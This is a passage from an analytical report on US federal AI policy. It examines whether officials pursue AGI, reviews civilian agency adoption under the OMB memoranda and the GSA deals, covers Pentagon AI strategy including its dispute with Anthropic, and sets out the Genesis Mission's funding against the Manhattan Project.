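Officials' beliefs about AGI can explain why a government has no programme to build it. If Sacks was right that no company would get far ahead of the others, the government had little to gain from a crash project and much more to gain from making American products the world's default. The Action Plan's export proposals and the decision to sell chips to China are consistent with that view. His post came out seventeen days after the plan, so it can't prove the drafters' reasons, but he signed the plan's introduction and probably already held this opinion when it was published.

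Officials' beliefs about AGI don't reliably predict what a government will do. Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably arrive within the decade, but the memorandum he worked on still left private companies to build it. An official who thinks AGI is hype may cut regulations and speed up power plant construction because doing so is good for business, which also helps the companies trying to build AGI. Doubting AGI may even make this easier, since an official who doesn't expect the companies to succeed has less reason to ask what they would owe the public if they did.

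The influence of these beliefs also depends on who holds them. Sacks's opinions carried the most weight while he worked in the White House, and his successors may not share them. Kratsios has a formal task that could change the law, but he has said little about AGI in public. Trump can overrule both men, and he has expressed firm opinions about extinction and China but has not said how capable he expects AI to become. The administration's policy therefore does not follow from a single forecast.

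These officials' statements can still count against the idea that a secret consensus about AGI drives American policy. If it did, Sacks would have had to argue publicly against the policy's main premise, and the president would have had to approve chip sales that undercut it. A simpler explanation is that most of these officials wanted American companies to stay ahead, disliked rules that might slow them down, and could act on either preference without agreeing about AGI.

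## Is the government adopting AI as its strategy says it should?

Federal agencies take orders from the president, so their use of AI is a fair test of whether the government is carrying out its adoption strategy. Agencies were already behind in April 2025, when Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for a "widening gap in adopting AI" (White House, 2025). Since then, most federal employees have gained access to a leading chatbot, and agencies have reported many more uses of AI. It is harder to establish whether their work has changed much.

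### What the rules require

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued two sets of rules on 3 April 2025. One of them, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, mostly requires agencies to appoint officials and produce documents. Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer. The main departments and agencies had 90 days to set up a governance board and 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI. Civilian agencies must also list their uses of AI every year. Many of these requirements date from the Biden administration.

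M-25-21 is stricter about "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, safety, benefits or jobs. An agency must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. From April 2026 agencies had to stop using systems that did not meet these requirements, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. But the phrase "principal basis" is very open to interpretation. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) describes advice from the government's personnel office that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside these rules.

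According to one line in M-25-21, agency policies should, where possible, favour models that need less data and compute and are easier to explain. This fits badly with an interest in AGI, because frontier models usually need more data and compute and are harder to explain.

OMB's second memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers purchasing. It tells agencies to encourage competition, buy American AI and avoid expensive dependence on a single vendor. Contracts must permanently bar companies from training commercial models on non-public agency data unless the agency explicitly agrees. A government that prioritized AGI might well have offered AI labs that data.

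OMB issued a third memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025 to carry out Trump's order against "woke AI". The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires new contracts for language models to include terms on truthful and ideologically neutral answers. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of how they trained and tested the model, and an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. These contract requirements concern a model's accuracy and politics and do not set a level of ability.

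### Chatbots for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, did more than OMB to give federal employees access to AI. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that any agency could have the business version of ChatGPT for a total of $1. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the earlier price was $191 per user per year (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*). Google and Anthropic made similar offers. GSA also opened USAi, a free platform where agencies could try several companies' models without each going through months of security approval.

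According to GSA, the AI deals expanded access for about 3.5 million employees and saved about $1.4 billion. The 3.5 million figure is roughly the whole federal workforce, including troops, so it measures access rather than use. The savings are about $400 per employee, but agencies probably would never have bought that many subscriptions at full price, so much of this may be money they were never going to spend.

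Figures on actual use are rarer. Jamison (2026) reported in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* that more than 70% of staff at the Office of Personnel Management use language models. Anthropic reported in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that federal civilian use of Claude grew about twentyfold in a year, but gave no starting figure. OpenAI reports more than a million users across federal, state and local government. Many public employees evidently use these products, but none of these figures shows whether they process claims any faster.

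The low prices may also lead the government to pay more later. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who argues that the discounts have already taken away the government's bargaining power. Once employees have built months of work around one chatbot, moving them to another is disruptive even if the contract allows it. Under M-25-22, agencies were already supposed to avoid this sort of dependence.

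The terms of the first renewals were milder than that warning might suggest. Under a 27-month renewal that began in October 2026, OpenAI charges agencies by usage, at half its normal price and with no minimum. Anthropic offers 40% off. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage charges for USAi (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). GSA justifies the charge by saying that it handles the "boring" work of buying and testing models, and it says agencies are moving from small pilots to operational use (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*).

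Ordering a chatbot for $1 revealed almost nothing about an agency's priorities. Adoption is easier to judge when vendors charge commercial rates, because an agency then has to give up something else to keep using the chatbot.

### Counting uses of AI

The best overall picture comes from *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, an April 2026 study by the Brookings think tank. It combines the yearly inventories from 2023 to 2025 with federal job listings, OMB memoranda, public comments to the White House and 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies.

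| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded uses of AI | 710 | about 2,130 | about 3,600 |
| Share from the five agencies with most uses | 65.5% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Average per large agency | – | 114 | 211 |
| Average per midsize agency | – | 32 | 48 |
| Average per small agency | – | 4 | 5 |

The number of agencies reporting any AI use rose from 21 to 41 between 2023 and 2025, but most of the growth in reported uses since 2024 has come from large agencies. In 2025 the health department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice accounted for more than half of all reported uses, while 11 small agencies reported 60 in total.

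An entry in the inventory doesn't necessarily mean that an agency is using AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. Agencies must include projects still in development and ones they have abandoned since the last inventory, and when in doubt they should include a project. The form has a field for expected benefits but none for the number of users, the cost or the measured results.

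Agencies also count AI systems differently. *AI in the Federal Government*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, found that the Energy Department had listed one AI-assisted word processor three times. The Justice Department listed 240 systems, but they served only about 100 to 110 distinct purposes, and 12 of the systems read licence plates. Brookings found that some agencies listed ordinary statistics software and others left it out. Clearer instructions from OMB probably account for some of the growth too, because they prompted agencies to report existing uses of AI.

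The count can miss heavy use as well. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. If a department has 50,000 employees drafting letters with ChatGPT and five lawyers trying out a research tool, the drafting may appear only as a line on the list of common uses, while the lawyers' trial gets its own entry. The inventories are therefore a poor guide to how much civilian agencies depend on AI, though a reasonable one to how many projects they have tried. They also leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

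Nearly 60% of the AI uses whose stage Brookings could determine were in pilots or at an earlier stage. More than 85% of entries for high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risks. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards themselves in place, so they may since have supplied some of the missing information.

The shortage of staff looks more serious. Of about 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016, a little over 1,600 mentioned AI skills. Such listings peaked at 318 in 2024, during a Biden hiring drive. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. A keyword search will miss some relevant posts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall. The Trump administration also cut jobs, and recent hires were the easiest to dismiss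 because they had less protection. Brookings could not establish how many of the new AI specialists left.

### Schools, workers and small firms

Outside its own offices, the government can mostly only encourage AI adoption. In April 2025 Trump signed an order on AI education that created a White House task force and a national competition for students. The order also directed the Education and Labor Departments to favour AI training in their existing grant programmes. The Labor Department has since produced an AI literacy framework, and its roughly $50 million in retraining grants comes to about 30 cents per American worker. Few results have been measured, as the Wilson Center's audit also found.

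State, local and tribal governments can also get the discounts in GSA's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be one of the cheaper ways to spread AI, because the companies bear the cost of the discounts.

The Small Business Administration is the obvious agency to help small firms, but it has trouble with its own AI. In September 2026 its inspector general found that it needed a governance board and a strategy for generative AI (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). M-25-21 had required the board by July 2025. The agency is hardly in a strong position to advise small firms, though this isn't evidence about the firms themselves.

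### Is adoption a way to prepare for AGI?

Some people want the government to adopt AI faster because they are concerned about AGI. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a government that can't use AI won't be able to respond to the dangers of advanced AI or oversee the companies building it.

The argument is that adopting AI gradually now would be safer than waiting, for three reasons. Advanced AI may cause problems too fast and too technical for an ordinary bureaucracy to handle, and regulators without good tools might not even know what companies and their systems were doing. Companies that use AI well could also gain wealth and political influence that a slower government would struggle to check. And an agency that delays may end up adopting AI in a crisis, with less time for testing and fewer suppliers to choose from.

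If this is right, a one-dollar chatbot helps a little in preparing for AGI, whatever GSA intended, and the government doesn't seem to have to choose between adoption and AGI.

Officials who use current models every day, which Buchanan could not do in the White House, will probably be better at judging the companies' claims.

But the argument supports adoption in particular places. Vaintrob wants priority for agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (which tests AI) and the bureau that enforces export controls, both in the Commerce Department, and the Homeland Security agency that defends civilian computer networks. The two departments were among the five with the most recorded AI uses in 2023, but neither was in 2025. Those counts are too crude to prove neglect, since one good tool for testing models could matter more than a hundred transcription programs. Still,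 OMB's rules give these agencies no priority. Vaintrob also considers technical staff critical, because they can build and test systems without relying on a vendor, and the government seems to have gone backwards on hiring them.

Vaintrob accepts that agencies that rely heavily on AI companies may find it harder to supervise them, and that government demand could encourage a race. Buying software also wouldn't give an agency the legal authority it would need to stop a dangerous model.

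Forethought's argument implies that adopting AI is partly a way to prepare for AGI, at least in the agencies that would have to deal with it. Adoption is still distinct from pursuing AGI, because the government could give every employee a chatbot without asking anyone to build a more capable one. Government purchases help fund the laboratories, but they contributed little when each agency paid only a dollar.

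### Who pays

None of OMB's three memoranda provides funding. M-25-21 tells agencies to allocate "appropriate resources" themselves, which is awkward because they start budgeting about a year and a half before a fiscal year begins. Planning for the fiscal year that started in October 2026 began around the time OMB issued M-25-21, before the dollar deals existed.

The Technology Modernization Fund is a central source of money for upgrading agencies' computer systems. Brookings reports that it has supported $51 million of AI-related projects, including $18.2 million for the State Department to use generative AI in diplomacy. Agencies generally have to repay the fund out of later savings or appropriations, which may discourage some from applying. The fund's legal authority also lapsed for two months before Congress renewed it.

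The government has therefore mainly told civilian agencies to adopt AI, and has provided a few modest funds to help. These agencies have named officials and deadlines for adoption, which is more than they have for AGI, but the deadlines are for appointments, documents and safeguards. OMB has set no target for how much faster an agency should answer a veteran's claim or issue a permit. AI companies covered most of the cost of the chatbots for the first year, and agencies must now pay that share from their own budgets.

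## Do the military and intelligence agencies want AGI or usable tools?

The military and intelligence agencies have more reason than civilian agencies to want AGI, because they would be the ones using it if it let its first owner disarm every rival. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has a budget of roughly a trillion dollars a year and long experience keeping secrets. But the plans it has published since 2025 are mostly about getting commercial models to troops and office staff quickly and making sure no supplier can cut off access.

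### What Trump ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's NSM-25. It predicts that AI will be among the most transformative technologies in the history of American national security. It refers to "the most advanced frontier models" but never to AGI or superintelligence, and it uses the broad definition of AI in the U.S. Code.

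The memorandum has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove barriers to using it and give their staff the best frontier models without delay. Under "adaptation", they should start from commercial or open-source products, bought from a range of suppliers and suited to the job. "Assurance" requires reliable, controllable systems. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. "Accountability" keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for how their people use AI, and forbids censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance.

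Only the adaptation pillar leaves the government much room to build its own AI, which agencies may do when security or mission needs make a commercial product unsuitable. An AGI programme would reverse this preference for buying over building, because its purpose would be to build something no company yet sells.

Trump gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The stated purpose was to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. The military can meet that goal by having the same models as the public, whereas a government racing to AGI would want models much more advanced than those the public can buy.

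The White House science adviser and budget director had 90 days, until 3 September, to produce a computing roadmap. The roadmap should include high-security AI facilities and a range for testing AI on national security tasks, "subject to the availability of appropriations". The same condition applies to an order to develop capabilities and best practices for making AI reliable and controllable. A general clause like the one in NSM-25 extends that condition to the whole memorandum.

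Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. That is a fair description of the safeguards, since NSM-25 called for tests of whether a model could automate the development of other models and the public text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent. But Biden's officials had also complained that agencies were too slow to use AI, and both presidents told those agencies to get it mainly from private laboratories.

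### Seven projects

Five months earlier, on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). It was the Pentagon's third strategy for speeding up AI in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The strategy does not mention AGI and relies mainly on seven "pace-setting projects".

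| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Use AI to improve military simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
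| Project Grant | Intelligence | Make deterrence more dynamic, with results that are easier to interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Administration and general use | Give leading commercial models to all three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration and general use | Work out how to deploy AI agents quickly and securely in office work |

These projects are organised much like the dedicated programme a government would need to pursue AGI. Each has a single leader who must show progress every month, and each had six months to give a first demonstration. But Hegseth asked for measurements of how fast the department deploys AI, how much people use it and what difference it makes to missions. No project has to produce a system with more general ability than current models.

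All seven are therefore about using AI, though some require serious engineering, such as building an agent that can help plan a campaign. Ender's Foundry might have wider uses, since AI developers can train models in simulated environments, but its stated purpose is to stay ahead of enemies who use AI. Hegseth also told the department to redesign its work as if "current AI technology" had existed when people first designed it, which suggests he did not expect AGI to make that technology obsolete within a year or two.

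The strategy calls military AI a race and an arms race, but the race it describes is mostly to integrate AI, with adoption rates among the "decisive variables". Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have meant "alignment" as AI researchers usually use it, getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended, which would make this a startling remark about safety. He may also have meant only that offices should not wait until they all agree.

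Another heading in the strategy, "Competition > Centralized Planning", is hard to reconcile with a Manhattan Project for AGI. Hegseth credits America's commercial lead to competition between small teams and wants the department to adopt the same approach. A year earlier, the Special Competitive Studies Project had recommended nearly the opposite when it proposed an AGI cluster on a military base under a general.

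The department has since started to reorganise itself around autonomous weapons. In October 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials had set deadlines for establishing it. A drone doesn't need general intelligence to find and hit tanks without a pilot, so a military can want many such drones without wanting AGI.

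### What the contracts with frontier laboratories buy

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the best-known military awards to frontier laboratories, worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The money was for "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a series of steps instead of only answering questions. The office called its approach "commercial-first" and said the awards would speed up the department's adoption of AI.

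On paper, OpenAI's contract looks more like research. According to HigherGov's contract record, *HQ08832590012*, the company is to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for warfighting and administration, with money from the department's research and development funds. This wording could cover work on more general systems.

The small amount committed makes it unlikely that the department's agreement with OpenAI has financed a serious attempt at AGI. The department committed $1,999,998 when it announced the award, about 1% of the ceiling. By 31 March 2026, it had extended the agreement to June 2027 and raised its potential value by one dollar. The department may also pay OpenAI through other agreements.

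Even the full $800 million would have had little effect on the laboratories' research. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) notes that the Pentagon might not exercise all the options included in that total, and that it was buying widely available commercial technology instead of funding military research. OpenAI had raised $40 billion in March 2025, fifty times the combined ceiling of the four contracts. The contracts look like a way for the department to learn how to apply the laboratories' models, and for the laboratories to learn what the department needs.

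### Half a million daily users

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide chatbot service, is the clearest case of the military buying existing AI. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and all the main military services adopted it as their preferred platform. A senior official told a conference in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of Trump's second term. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports his estimate that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had since used GenAI.mil, about 500,000 of them nearly every day.

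*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week. The two figures conflict unless officials were counting different things. Still, half a million regular users would be about one in six of the department's personnel. That is better evidence of adoption than the civilian agencies have offered, although it doesn't show how much the chatbots improve anyone's work.

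The service's popularity has created a compute problem for the department. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that the spread of AI into everything scared him, mainly because there wasn't enough compute. He wanted models of "the right size and scope and shape" for each task, to reduce the cost of running them. These priorities differ from those of an office trying to reach AGI, which would want the most capable general model it could get.

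### The dispute with Anthropic

In his January strategy, Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Purchasing officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. These requirements set up a conflict with labs that restrict how customers use their models.

Anthropic, which held one of the four 2025 awards, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions. It labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and effectively cut it off from government work, according to a news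 report carried by LexisNexis, while OpenAI won a contract to supply models for classified operations. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

Despite the break, the General Services Administration now has a discount deal with Anthropic for civilian agencies. The dispute still seems to have shaped NSPM-11. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as an offer of closer collaboration to companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands. The memorandum's assurance pillar stops suppliers from switching off a model during an operation. Another clause tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for important missions. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects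 the four pillars to become contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

The Pentagon reasonably argues that Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and that a commander should not have to wonder whether a supplier will disagree. But the law may not yet forbid forms of surveillance that AI has only recently made practical. NSPM-11 bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", so it would permit mass surveillance that officials had authorised and no law prohibited. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) makes the broader complaint that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

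The dispute suggests that the military wants AI laboratories to be dependable suppliers with no veto over how it uses their products. The disputed terms covered uses of models the department could already buy, and did not require Anthropic to build more capable models or hand over unreleased ones. The Pentagon was also willing to lose one of a handful of frontier laboratories to get its way, which would be a strange risk for anyone who expected AGI to bring a decisive lead.

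The Pentagon found other suppliers, as a customer would. A government that thought Anthropic might be about to build AGI would have had more reason to take control of the company than to stop buying from it. Still, the dispute doesn't rule out another reading. Someone who expects AGI could argue that the Pentagon wanted to settle early whether a company or the government controls these systems, because that will matter a great deal if they soon become immensely powerful.

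### Which deadlines did officials meet?

NSPM-11's most closely watched deadline concerned Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on testing and deploying autonomous weapons. The directive dates from 2012 and was last updated in January 2023. Hegseth had until 3 September to issue a new version and must now review it every year, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In July the update was still pending, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, found that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. No new version seems to have been published by early December, when the department was already setting deadlines for a command that would fight with such weapons.

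The department did better at bringing in several vendors. It added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil on 31 August, about a month before the deadline for revising its purchasing procedures, but both took months to arrive. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* had named Grok as one of GenAI.mil's models in January, and Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that ChatGPT first went through months of security testing. In late September officials were still saying they were going to extend frontier models to secret and top-secret networks.

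Most of the other deadlines are hard to check from outside because they call for internal policies, partnerships that companies may prefer not to advertise, or documents that senior officials must review before publication. The computing roadmap and the test methods could exist without the public having seen them.

### Evidence that points towards AGI

A few of the military's demands fit an AGI strategy better than the rest. NSPM-11 promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which sounds a lot like the prize Aschenbrenner described. But the phrase could also mean a military that is much better than its rivals at using AI, and the orders that follow are mainly about achieving that.

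Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models "months or years old", and told his AI office to arrange for users to get the latest ones within 30 days of public release. That deadline makes sense if each new model is a large step towards AGI, but also if the military just wants up-to-date software. Because the 30 days begin at public release, the target doesn't give the military access to the more advanced systems that laboratories haven't released.

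Plans for computing facilities are the best evidence of an interest in AGI. The roadmap is supposed to provide secure facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", so officials are planning for models more powerful than today's. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes these facilities as places to "run" future systems, which suggests using finished models rather than training new ones, though a large enough data centre can do both. If the roadmap reserved one for training a government model with general abilities beyond anything on sale, the military would in effect be pursuing AGI.

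NSPM-11 also offers the laboratories substantial help against spies. Officials had 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. These could include sharing intelligence on threats, vetting staff, protecting data centres and doing security research that companies can't do alone. The partnerships are also meant to guard against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The memorandum does not mention model weights, but most of these measures would make them harder to steal. This goes well beyond the Action Plan's advice to collaborate with laboratories and is close to what people who want a race to AGI have asked for. The help enables AGI if the laboratories succeed, but it doesn't commit the government to that goal, because the risk of someone stealing a model that was merely good at hacking would be reason enough to provide it.

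Stanley dismissed calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". Congress has ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AGI.

Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex and refers to special initiatives in other classified annexes, and Trump ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11 by 3 September. An annex could contain an order to build AGI, and outsiders can't rule that out. But an annex could not fund the project, although Congress could do so through a classified budget. As with a secret Chinese programme, a project of that size would also be hard to hide, especially if it hired many of the researchers who now work for the AI laboratories. A secret study of AGI, or a plan for responding to a Chinese breakthrough, would be much easier to hide and seems much more likely.

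## Is the Genesis Mission a Manhattan Project for AGI?

On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort comparable "in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials also compared the mission's scale to that of the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project was a natural comparison for the Energy Department because the department and its national laboratories partly grew out of it.

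A year before Trump's order, the U.S.-China Commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. The order also compares its mission to the Manhattan Project, but Section 2(a) defines that mission as an effort "to accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery".

### What the department has to build

Trump assigned the energy secretary to carry out the mission and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to provide general leadership. The mission's director is Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM.

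The core of the mission is the American Science and Security Platform. It is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, decades of federal scientific data, AI agents, robotic laboratories and "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models trained for a particular field such as chemistry.

Suppose chemists want a cheaper way to extract rare-earth metals from American ore. A model trained on the laboratories' data proposes molecules that might bind to the metals. An agent simulates them on a supercomputer and picks the most promising. A robotic laboratory then makes and tests those. The results go back into the data, and the model proposes more molecules. Scientists can already do each of these steps, but the platform is meant to connect them.

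The order set these deadlines:

| Date | Task for the energy secretary |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 22 February | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 24 March | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more data |
| 22 July | Review laboratories and factories where AI could direct robots |
| 21 August | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
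| 24 November | Report to the president, then again every year |

The August deadline comes closest to a technical milestone, but it depends on available appropriations and sets no level of ability for the AI.

The list of challenges has grown from 26 to 33. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress, found that the first 26 came largely from projects the laboratories were already running. The challenges include cheaper nuclear power, forecasts of water supply and the digitisation of old nuclear records. Some would use AI to speed up permits and other office work, so the mission is partly an adoption programme for the Energy Department. One challenge, building better data centres faster, could fairly directly help a company training AGI.

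### Twice as much science

The mission's declared goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year. Progress toward it is hard to measure because the easiest things to count are papers and patents, and AI could produce many more of those without anyone learning much.

Some of the targets are more concrete. The nuclear challenge aims to halve reactor development time and cut operating costs by more than half. Gil wants quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within ten years, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). More general AI might help with all of these, but none requires it. Even if a company built AGI next year, the fusion target could go unmet, because somebody would still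 have to build the plants.

The order does not mention AGI or propose training a general frontier model. Neither does the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget request for the office that would run Genesis.

The department's more recent announcements can sound closer to the U.S.-China Commission's proposal, but the projects announced in October 2026 are recognisably ordinary science. The department promised that they would "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence (SI) for science", nine days after Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence". According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), a team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. Fermilab will use AI to design chips for extreme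 cold and radiation, and a fusion company will build a detailed simulation of its demonstration device. The 12 largest awards total $159 million, an average of about $13 million each.

### Who is paying

The department asked Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee Genesis and help pay for several AI supercomputers. Congress had given the office nothing in the previous two years.

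The administration planned to take the money from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee left the money out of the bill it approved in April. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reported that the committee supported Genesis but wanted more detail about its costs and infrastructure. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its bill until 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

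Sources disagree about where the $1.2 billion would come from. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* describes it as a reallocation from the Office of Science, the department's main funder of basic research. This doesn't match the Congressional Research Service's account, but the administration proposed cutting that office by $1.1 billion in the same budget, so scientists had reason to suspect a connection. Gil has disputed reports that he is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

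Genesis has so far relied on other money:

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Awards to develop the platform | $320 million | Awarded |
| Research projects, opened to applicants in March 2026 | $293 million | First projects selected in July |
| New office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Requested |
| Partners' contributions | $2.5 billion | Pledged by November 2026, in AI tools and computing |

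The first two rows total $613 million. IFP explains that most of that came from the department's regular budget, including money for work already under way. Some of the rest came from Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, which gave the department $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. Congress has therefore funded part of this work, but as AI for science rather than as an AGI project.

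The value of the partners' commitments is the least certain figure. The first 24 organisations to sign agreements included OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) valued its partners' commitments at just over $800 million, and by November its estimate had tripled. The July commitments included computing credits, cloud services, access to models, expertise and some cash. Computing credits may cost a company much less than their list price, so the total may overstate what partners are giving up, as with the claimed savings on one-dollar chatbots.

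### How the cost compares

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, nearly all of it spent between 1942 and 1946. Consumer prices have risen roughly eighteenfold since 1945, so that is about $36 billion in today's dollars. Apollo cost about $25 billion, and prices have risen roughly tenfold since its spending peaked in the mid-1960s, so that is about $250 billion today.

Spending as a share of the economy is a better measure of national effort, because the country is much richer now. This table divides each programme's peak-year spending by the size of the economy that year. For Genesis, the calculation assumes that Congress grants the 2027 request in full and that the economy is roughly $32 trillion.

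| | Manhattan Project, 1945 | Apollo, 1966 | Genesis, 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending that year | $0.9 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Size of the economy | $228 billion | $815 billion | $32,000 billion |
| Share of the economy | 0.39% | 0.37% | 0.004% |

By this measure the Manhattan Project was about 100 times larger. To match it, the government would need to spend 0.39% of $32 trillion, or about $125 billion, in one year.

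This comparison slightly understates the resources available to Genesis, which can use existing laboratories and supercomputers, whereas the Manhattan Project had to build whole towns. But counting the entire 2026 budget of the Office of Science, $8.25 billion, would raise the share only to 0.026%, a fifteenth of the wartime figure. Adding the $613 million and all the partners' pledges to the 2027 request, as if all the money were spent in one year, gives $4.3 billion, or 0.013%.

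Trump's order compares urgency and ambition, which don't have to cost much. The officials who compared the programmes' scale have less of an excuse.

Private companies are spending on AI at the scale of the Manhattan Project. Gregory Allen said four of them planned to spend $300 billion on data centres and energy in 2025. That was about 1% of the US economy, more than double the peak share of either government programme.

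Genesis differs from the Manhattan Project in more than cost. IFP points out that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26". General Leslie Groves, who ran it, could judge any proposal by whether it would produce a bomb sooner. Gil has to weigh fusion against enzymes and the power grid, and each national laboratory has members of Congress who want it to get a share. IFP recommends choosing a handful of priorities, but the department has since added seven more.

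### The first year

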